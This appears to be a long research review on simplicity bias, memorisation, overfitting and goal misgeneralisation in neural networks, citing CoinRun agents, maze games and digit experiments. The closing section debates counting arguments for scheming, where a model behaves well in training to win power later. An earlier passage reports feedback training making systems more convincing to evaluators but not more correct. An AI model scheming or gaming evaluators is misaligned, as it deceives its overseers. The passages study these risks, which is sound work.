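All the agents trained for the same number of steps. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million different ones, so an agent with 100 levels must have played each one roughly 20,000 times. In a maze game, agents still overfit with much larger training sets. Those trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 mazes. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation all helped in CoinRun, and adding randomness to the agent's actions helped even more.

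Overfitting on 100 levels does not prove that the preference for simplicity is weak. A strong preference can reduce the amount of data a learner needs, but some problems still need a lot. The relevant sample size is the number of levels, and with 100 levels the inequality from the cow classifier guarantees only that the error of even a 200-bit rule is at most 84%. With 4,000 levels, the limit falls to 13%.

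Developers of language models have usually avoided overfitting by training on fresh text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied training when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They trained models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Repeated passes through the text improved predictions on held-out text at first, then made them worse. Increasing the size of the model also helped only up to a point. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for the number of passes that suited it best.

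The standard weight decay setting of 0.1 was far too low. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. For the two largest models, the best value shrank every weight by about 0.3% per step at the peak learning rate, compared with 0.01% at the standard setting. With the best values, larger models did better throughout the range tested. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that more repetition requires more weight decay, up to 1.6 for a model with only 30 million weights.

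The built-in preference was clearly not enough here. Defenders could reply that weight decay strengthens the same preference, since smaller weights give simpler functions in many untrained networks. That reply is plausible but unproven, and *Neural Redshift* found that smaller weights no longer have this effect with layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in language models.

Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss of a single well-tuned model would approach 3.43 as its size increased, whereas averaging the predictions of more and more separate models, each with 300 million weights, would bring the loss down to 3.34. With settings chosen for averaging, the limit fell to 3.27, although each model then had less weight decay, made more passes over the text and was more overfitted. A possible reason, which they cite from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that a single network tends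 to learn only one of several features that would each suffice, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

### How much a language model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the storage capacity of small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They trained the models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each with 2,048 possible values, so each sequence contained 704 bits of information and no pattern to learn. They then counted how many bits a trained model saved when used to compress its training sequences. As they added sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

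Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds up to 2 bits per weight in adapters, small sets of weights added to a pretrained model. Morris and colleagues point out that their measurements are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

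They then trained models on real text, counting as memorised only what a reference model trained on much more text could not predict. The models memorised small collections of text, and their predictions for new text began to improve only once the training text exceeded their capacity. The team suggests this may be because a model without room to store each example separately has to find patterns that many examples share. If so, generalisation would result from limited capacity, not from a built-in preference for simplicity.

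A lack of storage capacity cannot explain the image results. The small Inception network generalised even though it could have stored its 50,000 labels nearly eight times over, even at 0.78 bits per weight.

The difference may lie in how closely a good rule can fit the training data. A picture of a cow nearly always has the label "cow", so a network that has learned to recognise cows gains little by also memorising the pictures. But no rule fully determines the next word of a text, so a model that sees the same text many times can always reduce its training loss by memorising it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) recounts a result by Charton and Kempe that would also fit this explanation. On algorithmic tasks, where a rule does determine the answer, transformers with a fixed training budget can learn faster and better from a small set of repeated examples than from a larger set seen once.

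The capacity measurements also help explain why the models trained on scarce text overfitted. The best single model's loss of 3.43 corresponds to about 5 bits per token, so 200 million tokens contain roughly a billion bits that the model could not predict. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 300 million weights could store about that much.

### Why a single pass over the data proves little

Large-scale pretraining normally uses far more text than a model can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 tokens. The model therefore could not store its training text as a lookup table, even if it had no preference for simple functions.

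Pretraining also rarely repeats text, so the loss on each batch, measured before the model's weights are updated on it, is in effect a test loss. Memorising one batch does not help with the next. Cobbe and colleagues make the same point about agents that train on a new level every time, which cannot overfit to any subset of levels. Morris and colleagues predict that once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, it will be impossible to tell from its loss on a typical text whether that text was in the training data.

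The inequality used for the cow classifier suggests that a simplicity prior may hardly be needed here. Suppose the 8 billion weights take up 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits in all. If the 15 trillion tokens were independent examples, the inequality would cap the gap between training and test error at about 5 percentage points for every possible setting of the weights, simple or complex. But tokens in the same document are not independent, and if we count documents of 1,000 tokens as the examples instead, the inequality guarantees nothing. The effective number of examples is somewhere in between, so we can't infer the strength of the prior from the small gap.

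A language model's predictions for new text improve during pretraining, which a lookup table's would not, so models must have some useful inductive bias. But with so much data, a weak preference might do as well as a strong one. The strength of the preference will matter more if developers start to repeat their data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% each year, while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples.

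### Where simple functions do worse

The preference for simplicity also depends on how the network is built. *Neural Redshift* gave untrained networks random weights and measured how quickly their output changed across a grid of inputs. Networks with the common ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, greater depth and larger weights led to much more complex functions.

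Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, made the networks' functions simpler. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of transformers do, made them more complex. The number of neurons per layer had no effect. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of certain popular designs, not of neural networks in general.

Defenders can accept this, since those designs may have become popular because they generalise well. One result from the same experiments also supports them. With random weights, the "unbiased learner" produced output that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the researchers describe it as "practically useless".

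A more serious challenge is that the usual preference for simplicity is sometimes too strong. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design activation functions for particular tasks. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function's shape to improve performance on held-out examples. Each round started from new random weights and a new split of the data, so the function had to work for more than one training run.

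The learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU for classifying images, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant. The researchers then gave networks the same images but had them output the class as a single number instead of choosing among ten. ReLU networks did much worse on this version. The learned activation functions improved accuracy and led to networks that computed more complex functions.

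Teney and colleagues also tested 16 data sets of tables with columns such as dates and categories. Standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which classify by applying a series of tests to the columns. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees, and those with a separate learned function for each column sometimes beat them. Teney and colleagues explain that in a table, a small change such as a different day of the week can abruptly change the answer, whereas similar images usually have the same label. The best level of complexity varied between data sets, and simple functions were still best on some.

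These experiments used small networks on tasks the researchers chose because they expected simplicity to hurt. A network that does better with more complex functions may still prefer simple ones, just less strongly. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a stronger preference always gives better predictions. Too strong a preference can also hurt transformers. *Sometimes less is more* cites work on Boolean functions in which transformers' extreme simplicity bias made it possible to construct noisy data sets they could not learn from.

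### A missing theorem

How simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. The rule "if it is Saturday, answer yes" is short as a decision tree but awkward to build out of smooth curves. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this dependence undermines many explanations of generalisation.

Classical learning theory avoids the problem by measuring the complexity of a whole class of functions. The capacity of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a sheet of paper, the capacity is three, because lines can separate three suitably placed points in every way but cannot do this for any four. If the capacity is small compared with the number of training examples, with high probability *every* function in the class has about the same error on new data as on the training data. Any class with the same capacity gets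 the same guarantee, however complex its individual functions are.

This theorem can't explain why large networks generalise, because a network that can fit any labels on its training set has too much capacity for the guarantee to apply. For example, if 10% of all labels are wrong at random, a network that fits every training label has zero training error but still gets at least 10% of new labels wrong, however many examples it has seen.

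Newer explanations therefore rely on the simplicity of the single function that training selects from this rich class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects a single function's simplicity to generalisation in the way the classical theorem does for classes. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes this gap easy to miss.

Having few parameters does not make a class simple either, as their example of the curves sin(α*x*) shows. Let a positive value mean "camel" and a negative value "cow". Suppose the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 should be labelled cow, camel and cow. Setting α to 1011π achieves this:

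- At 0.1, α*x* is 101.1π and the sine is negative, so the label is "cow".
- At 0.01, α*x* is 10.11π and the sine is positive, so the label is "camel".
- At 0.001, α*x* is 1.011π and the sine is negative, so the label is "cow".

The digits of 1011 before the final 1 store the labels, with 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. A fourth point at 0.0001 would need one more digit, and so on. A single number can hold a lookup table of any size, so the class has infinite capacity.

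This example is a strong argument against measuring complexity by counting parameters, but a weaker one against measuring it by description length. α needs another digit for every label, so a measure in bits would correctly treat a long α as complex. Description length is still open to the objection that it depends on the choice of language, since a suitable encoding can make any given function short.

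### What defenders can reply

One reply is that the choice of encoding matters less as data accumulate. A function's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. That program might take thousands of bits, far more than the 180 bits that separated the colour rule from the shape rule, so the choice of encoding could decide the outcome with 1,000 photographs but would matter much less with a billion.

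Defenders can also define "simple" as "probable when the weights are random", so that the network itself determines which functions are simple. Under that definition, the inequality from the cow example is a theorem that does apply to individual functions.

Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate this reply. They acknowledge that compression bounds and some related results apply to single models, but note that these bounds are tight only if the data suit the prior. Suppose that, before seeing any photographs, someone invents a rule whose labels follow no pattern and gives it a 20-bit name. If the rule then classifies all 1,000 photographs correctly, the inequality caps its error at 9%, as it does for the 20-bit colour rule. A preference for simple rules is useful because of the nature of real photographs, which simple rules often fit and patternless ones do not.

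Defenders therefore need to assume that real data are structured in a way that suits networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to support this assumption. One could claim that the world is simple, but it would be circular to infer that from the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success. One could say that people create simple patterns when they collect and classify data, though this works less well for text that developers have copied from the internet with little processing. Or one could defend the assumption one field at a time, which they regard as a retreat from a general principle. They cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who argue that real images have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

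The assumption has some independent support. Ordinary file compressors shrink text and photographs but not random bits, so we can detect structure in these data without a neural network. This does not prove that networks are biased towards the right kind of structure, or that the link between a picture and its label is simple. In the random-label experiments, researchers removed that link and kept everything else the same. The networks stopped generalising, so an explanation has to include both the network's bias and the structure of the data.

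A compression bound for a particular trained network does not need that assumption, because the bound holds even if nobody knows why the compressed file is short. The philosophical objection therefore weakens claims about *why* networks generalise more than it weakens measurements showing that a given network does.

Some recent evidence links the simplicity of individual networks to generalisation more directly. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted polynomials to a network's output along straight lines between data points. They then averaged the degrees of each polynomial's terms, giving more weight to terms with large coefficients. This average, the "effective degree", is higher for more irregular functions. Across 27 training configurations of an image classifier, networks with a lower effective degree tended to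 have a smaller generalisation gap, and effective degree tracked the gap better than the other measures tested. Penalising a high effective degree during training also improved generalisation on several kinds of task.

That last result is stronger than a correlation, because the researchers changed the simplicity of the networks and observed the effect. But it is not a theorem, and other reasonable measures of simplicity can rate the model with the higher test error as simpler. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a linear method on handwritten digits and measured simplicity by the overall size of its coefficients, where smaller means simpler. Preprocessing the images raised that size from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

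## When the simplest rule that fits the data is the wrong one

Some researchers think networks misgeneralise because they prefer simple rules, as when a classifier distinguishes cows from camels by the colour of the ground. They worry more about this than about whether the preference is strong enough to prevent overfitting.

### One simple feature among many complex ones

To test how far the preference for simplicity goes, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built a dataset with 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020). They measured a feature's complexity by the number of cut-offs a classifier needs to separate the two classes. The simple feature needs only one, because positive values mean one class and negative values the other. The classes alternate in five bands along the number line for each of the other 49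 features, which therefore need four cut-offs each.

After training, the researchers randomly shuffled the values of some features between test examples and measured how well the network's scores still ranked the two classes (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Shuffling the simple feature lowered this measure from 1.0 to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 complex features left it at 1.0 and barely changed the scores for individual examples. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. A wide network still ignored the complex features when there were 249 of them.

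The networks could have learned the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple one, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the others. The researchers also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, relies almost entirely on the simple feature. The proof applies to a simplified version of the data, with one simple feature, one feature that alternates in three bands, and noise.

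They repeated the experiment with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, and changing the photograph had no effect on their answers. One of the four could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the photograph was the only useful information.

A network that ignores a feature also remains just as confident when that feature contradicts its answer. Averaging several networks did not help much, because separately trained networks all ignored the same complex features. Kim and colleagues argue that averaging helps because separate networks learn different features, so their explanation seems to apply only when the features are similarly simple.

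Most surprisingly, the networks relied on a simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In a tenth of the examples, the simple feature's value fell in a narrow band around zero where it carried no information, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. The complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks got about 95% of test examples right but 98% to 99.9% of training examples, so they must have memorised many of the uninformative ones. In this case the preference for simplicity also led to some overfitting.

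These data sets are artificial, and Shah, Tamuly and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, declined to raise its score because other reviewers thought its claims were too broad. In ordinary photographs, simple and complex features are rarely so clearly separated, and few features predict the label perfectly.

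A medical case suggests that something similar can happen with real data. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect tumours in images of prostate tissue. Each sample had an ordinary colour photograph of the stained tissue and an infrared image with ten channels of chemical information. The infrared images should have been more useful, but networks trained on them got 76.4% of test images right, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on the photographs.

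The infrared images contained enough information for a classifier to reach 83.2% accuracy when it was trained on imitation photographs that another network had made from them. The researchers then reduced each infrared image to its average spectrum, which removes all shape and texture, and trained new networks on the result. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, whereas doing the same to the photographs lowered it by more than 20 points. The infrared networks had apparently learned little beyond the average spectrum, which predicts tumours fairly well. Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. The experiments clearly show which cue the networks used, but the researchers did not vary simplicity to test this explanation.

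### The agent that ran past the coin

Agents can learn goals in the same way. In the standard form of CoinRun, the game Cobbe and colleagues used to measure overfitting to small numbers of levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so going to the right earns the same reward as getting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this agent as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

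An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its score can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 with the coin placed at random. It collected the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right, without any input from the screen, collected it in 55.5%. The researchers suggest the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

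Langosco and colleagues looked more closely at the two parts of their agent, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end of a level, with no discernible difference when the coin was present. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

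In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which improved its results. But when the agent's internal state determined when it asked, it asked only after something had gone wrong, and further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. The network had apparently discarded the information that would have revealed the problem, as in the experiments with artificial features.

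When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

The agent could have learned many odd rules that also fitted the changed levels, such as going right except in the particular levels where the coin is elsewhere. "Get the coin" is probably the shortest rule that fits both kinds of level, so the simplicity bias that had favoured running to the right now favoured getting the coin. People debating whether AI systems will learn the intended goals often cite the 2% result for this reason.

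Armstrong and colleagues showed that training data can lack just one bit of the information needed to identify the intended goal. Their company's proprietary method compared the training levels with unlabelled new ones and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person chose between two pictures, one for each goal. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. Adding more of the original levels could not have supplied the information in that choice.

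### Counting the bits of the rule and its errors

These results raise the question of when a network will give up a simple rule for a better one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer it by treating learning as compression. Imagine that two people have the same photographs, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She can do this in two parts:

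1. She sends a rule that predicts the labels. This costs as many bits as the rule's description.
2. She sends whatever the receiver needs to recover the true labels from the predictions. If the rule gave the true label a probability *p*, this costs log₂(1/*p*) bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident mistake costs a lot.

The total for N examples is

bits for the rule + N × (average bits per label)

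and the ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total. The first part is paid once, while the second grows with the data.

Suppose a simple rule takes 20 bits and is wrong 5% of the time, and the intended rule takes 200 bits and is never wrong. With the simple rule, each correctly predicted label costs log₂(1/0.95), or 0.074 bits, and each mistake costs log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, which is about 0.286 bits per example. The sender could also skip the rules and list the labels, at one bit each if the two classes are equally common. The totals in bits are then:

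| Examples | List of labels | 20-bit rule, 5% errors | 200-bit rule, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 49 | 200 |
| 629 | 629 | 200.1 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 306 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,884 | 200 |

Up to about 28 examples, memorising the labels gives the shortest total description, which is overfitting. From there until 629 examples, the simple rule gives the shortest description, and after that the intended rule does. The intended rule takes 180 more bits to describe than the simple rule but saves 0.286 bits per example on encoding errors, so it makes up the difference after 180 / 0.286 ≈ 629 examples.

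If the simple rule makes no errors in training, a more complex rule has no errors to correct, so no amount of such data will favour it over the simple one, just as more ordinary photographs never rule out the colour rule. The standard CoinRun levels are an example, because going right always leads to the coin.

An ideal compressor keeps a simple rule that is never wrong, but eventually abandons one that is rarely wrong. If the rule is wrong on 1% of examples, the switch comes after about 2,200 examples, and at 0.1% it comes after about 15,800. But the number of errors the rule has made by then is similar: 31 at a 5% error rate, 22 at 1% and 16 at 0.1%. The switch depends roughly on the number of counterexamples seen, and much less on their share of the data.

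The same arithmetic may explain why the networks in the first experiment kept relying on an unreliable feature. That feature was uninformative in a tenth of the examples, and each of those labels took one bit to encode, so relying on it added only 0.1 bits per example on average. If the complex rule were 180 bits longer than the simple one, as in the table, it would take 1,800 examples to make up the difference. When no simple rule is available, a 200-bit rule becomes shorter than a list of labels after only 200 examples. A network can therefore have enough data to learn a complex feature on its own but too little for that feature to displace a simpler one.

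### Where real agents need more counterexamples

Later experiments with agents are harder to explain by counting counterexamples. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out that the CoinRun researchers tested no share of random levels between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a proxy required different behaviour. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and in another the cheese was usually on a dish.

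With ordinary training, agents in the dish game reliably pursued the cheese once about 1% of training levels were such distinguishing levels. The corner game and a game with keys and chests each required about 10%. Training kept generating new levels, so agents at 1% presumably saw far more than a few dozen counterexamples, yet they still learned the wrong goal in two of the three games.

A theorem in the same paper offers an explanation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses reward only in the distinguishing levels, so if their share is α, its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the average reward is within a small margin ε of the best, it can leave the agent pursuing the proxy whenever α is no larger than ε. An ideal compressor would keep saving bits as long as it made mistakes, but real training often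 stops when the remaining mistakes are too rare to affect the average much.

This theorem proves that training can end at the wrong goal, whatever the agent's inductive bias. A preference for simplicity would be one reason why it does.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the agent's reward and the best possible reward in that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it is trained on more of those levels. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. A version that estimated the best reward did worse than ordinary training in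 the game with keys and chests.

If the original levels contain no counterexamples, these methods can help only if they create some. They also need a reward signal that is correct in the new levels.

### More data can help or harm

Marty and colleagues tested their compression account on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit by whether it was 5 or higher, which depends on its shape. The researchers then added other clues and compared the amount of data at which networks switched from one clue to another with the amount the account predicted.

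To do this, they had to measure the length of each rule in bits. They trained networks on data in which only one clue was informative, using more and more examples, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network reached its final performance. A rule that takes thousands of examples to learn therefore counts as longer than one that takes a few. As with the definition based on random weights, what counts as simple depends on the network, but here "simple" just means learnable from few examples.

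In the first experiment, colour predicted the label 75% of the time and shape always predicted it. Networks relied on colour when trained on small data sets and on shape when trained on larger ones. Adding data therefore made the networks more robust to a later change in the colours. When colour was less reliable, networks began to rely on shape at smaller data set sizes, as the account predicts.

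In the second experiment, the intended rule, which used shape, was less reliable than its rival. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Half the digits followed one colour code and half followed the reverse, which made colour useless by itself. But a column of pixels at the edge of each picture contained one of 100 small patterns, and each pattern belonged to one of the two codes. A network that memorised the patterns could use them to identify the code and then predict the label from the colour without error.

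With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on shape, but with more they switched to the patterns and colours, which would fail on new patterns. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the shape rule takes 200 bits to describe and the pattern rule takes 3,200 (100 patterns of 32 pixels each). If the shape rule is wrong 15% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.61 bits per example. After about 4,900 examples, those corrections exceed the 3,000-bit difference between the rules, and the pattern rule gives the shorter total description.

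More data helped when the intended rule was the more accurate one, and did harm when a complicated unintended rule predicted the training labels even better. Marty and colleagues infer that a network can learn the intended rule within a limited range of data sizes. With less data it uses a shortcut, and with more it exploits details of the training environment, so limiting the data can protect against misgeneralisation.

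Across all versions of the two experiments, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. This is strong support within a narrow range. The networks had only two hidden layers, the pictures were tiny, and the researchers had designed the clues to be separate. The networks also shifted gradually between clues, using both for a while, whereas the ideal compressor switches all at once. Most real tasks have many overlapping, partly reliable clues, which Marty and colleagues acknowledge their account does not yet cover.

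### Causes other than simplicity

The experiment with patterns also counts against blaming misgeneralisation on simplicity bias. The networks ended up with the wrong rule because the intended feature was noisy. The wrong rule was the more complex of the two, so a stronger preference for simplicity would have kept the networks on the right one for longer.

Developers who train language models on human feedback face a similar situation, because raters make mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that the feedback is accurate enough for the intended behaviour to be the simplest fit. The model would then not learn the mistakes, much as a straight line fitted to data misses a few stray points. This works only if the mistakes have no simple pattern of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better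 at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. If "be convincing" is a short rule and raters reward it consistently, a preference for simplicity won't stop the model from learning it.

How often rewards occur can matter too. In another game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory. The paper suggests that the agent may have learned to value keys because they turn up more often than the reward, which is a different advantage from being simple to describe.

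The order of training also affects the result. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a second target. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects it had not been trained on. The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of new pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

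Agents remained somewhat attracted to features of the first target, even when the second target lacked them. If both targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second target's new features. Two agents trained on such a pair of targets in opposite orders could end up with considerably different preferences, which a fixed ranking of rules by simplicity cannot explain.

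The easiest features also differ between agents. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour. But Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

Defenders can reply that simplicity is relative to the network's current state, so rules that use familiar features become shorter after the first stage of training. This is reasonable, but if people call a rule simple only after seeing a network learn it, the reply can explain any result. Testing the claim requires measuring simplicity beforehand, as Marty and colleagues did by training on each clue separately. The CoinRun experiments did not include such a measurement. "Go right" is plausibly a shorter rule than "find the coin", since a program can follow it without any input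 from the screen, but the experiments do not show that the agent learned it because it was shorter.

### When a stronger preference helps, harms or changes nothing

Under the two-part total, a stronger preference for simplicity would delay the switch to the intended rule. Suppose a learner counts each bit of the rule's description twice and each bit for errors once. The intended rule's extra 180 bits then count as 360, so the learner switches from the simple rule after about 1,257 examples instead of 629. With 1,000 examples, this learner would still use the simple rule, while the ordinary learner would already use the intended one.

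The effect depends on how the intended rule compares with its main rival:

| The unintended rule is… | Example | Effect of a stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| simpler, but makes errors in training | Colour in the first digit experiment | Harmful, since the switch to the intended rule needs more data |
| simpler, with no errors in training | Going right in the standard CoinRun levels | None, since the unintended rule wins anyway |
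| more complex, but fits the training labels better | Patterns in the second digit experiment, or memorised labels | Helpful, since the switch away from the intended rule needs more data |
| more complex, and fits no better | A needlessly elaborate version of the intended rule | None, since the intended rule wins anyway |

In the first and third rows, the effect appears only if the amount of data is between the old and new switch points. With far more data, the errors dominate the total and both learners choose the more accurate rule.

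The second row is the most worrying for safety, because changing the strength of the simplicity preference cannot fix it. Even a learner with no such preference would not favour the intended rule. Developers can change the outcome only with data on which the two rules disagree, or with a network for which the intended rule is the shorter one.

A real task can also have several wrong rules that compete with the intended one, such as a crude shortcut and a complicated quirk of the training data. Doubling the weight on description length then doubles both the amount of data the network needs to abandon the shortcut and the amount at which it starts to exploit the quirk. The same change would therefore leave one developer's network using the shortcut instead of the intended rule, while stopping another's, trained on a larger data set, from exploiting the quirk.

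## Does the rarity of overfitting count against misaligned goals?

Further training on the same kind of data can't remove a rule that makes no errors on that data. Some researchers think a great many goals could survive training for this reason, because a model that can detect that it is in training may have a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Most of the goals that training could produce would then be unintended. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, networks should overfit, but they mostly don't.

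### Counting goals

Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. The model could get high reward for any of these reasons:

- It wants gold coins, as its developers intended.
- It wants something that nearly always comes with gold coins, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the right.
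- It wants the reward itself.
- It wants something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time, and it collects coins because a good training record will bring it power later.

Each of the first three reasons requires a fairly specific goal. The last, scheming, works with almost any long-term goal, whether it concerns paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue such goals. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that get high reward, if we count models by their possible goals. Other things being equal, we should then expect training to produce a schemer.

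Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he does not rely on it. It assumes that training is equally likely to pick each model with high reward, and he sees no good reason to believe that. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where Bob ate. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio hardly matters. If we don't know what he prefers, the ratio gives us some information, but it would be rash to put the odds that he ate Chinese food at ten to one.

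He also warns against ignoring the power of selection. People build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. In his toy example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then cancel the schemers' advantage in numbers, and a large training run may have more than a million. But however many steps there are, they can eliminate schemers only if schemers do worse than other models on something that training responds to.

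Carlsmith does find the version he calls "hazy" persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. By contrast, nobody takes seriously the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that is just one odd goal among many. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, and that he may find it persuasive partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

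### The same argument for overfitting

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, set out a parallel argument with a false conclusion:

1. To generalise, a network has to compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs.
3. Among the networks that fit the training data, there are therefore more that overfit than generalise.
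4. Other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

They apply it to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems and 19,999 answers (0 to 19,998). A function assigns one answer to each problem, so the number of functions is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set contained 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all of them right, so the training data reduce the exponent by only about 4,267.

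A function drawn at random from those that fit the training data would get about 5,000 of the other 100 million problems right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions with more than 50% test accuracy was too small for their software to compute. Using logarithms, we can estimate it at roughly one in 10^185,000,000, yet networks trained on this task generalise.

The parody also implies that larger networks will generalise worse, because they can express more functions. Belrose and Pope respond that wider networks usually do better and never do worse, at least when developers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the width. "Never" is too strong as a general rule, because Kim and colleagues found that a larger language model did worse on repeated text until they increased its weight decay. But the usual trend contradicts the parody's prediction. Researchers have also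 deliberately trained networks into bad solutions, so one cannot save the parody's premises by supposing that networks are unable to represent them.

This conclusively refutes the assumption that training picks uniformly among the functions that fit. The experiments with random weights are further evidence against it, since a single Boolean function out of 3 × 10³⁸ accounted for about 1% of all draws. It is less clear how much the argument about schemers depends on this assumption. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Carlsmith had explained the strict version without endorsing it. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails too, because many people once felt that there were "lots of ways" for a large network to overfit, and that overfitting therefore deserved substantial weight, and they were wrong.

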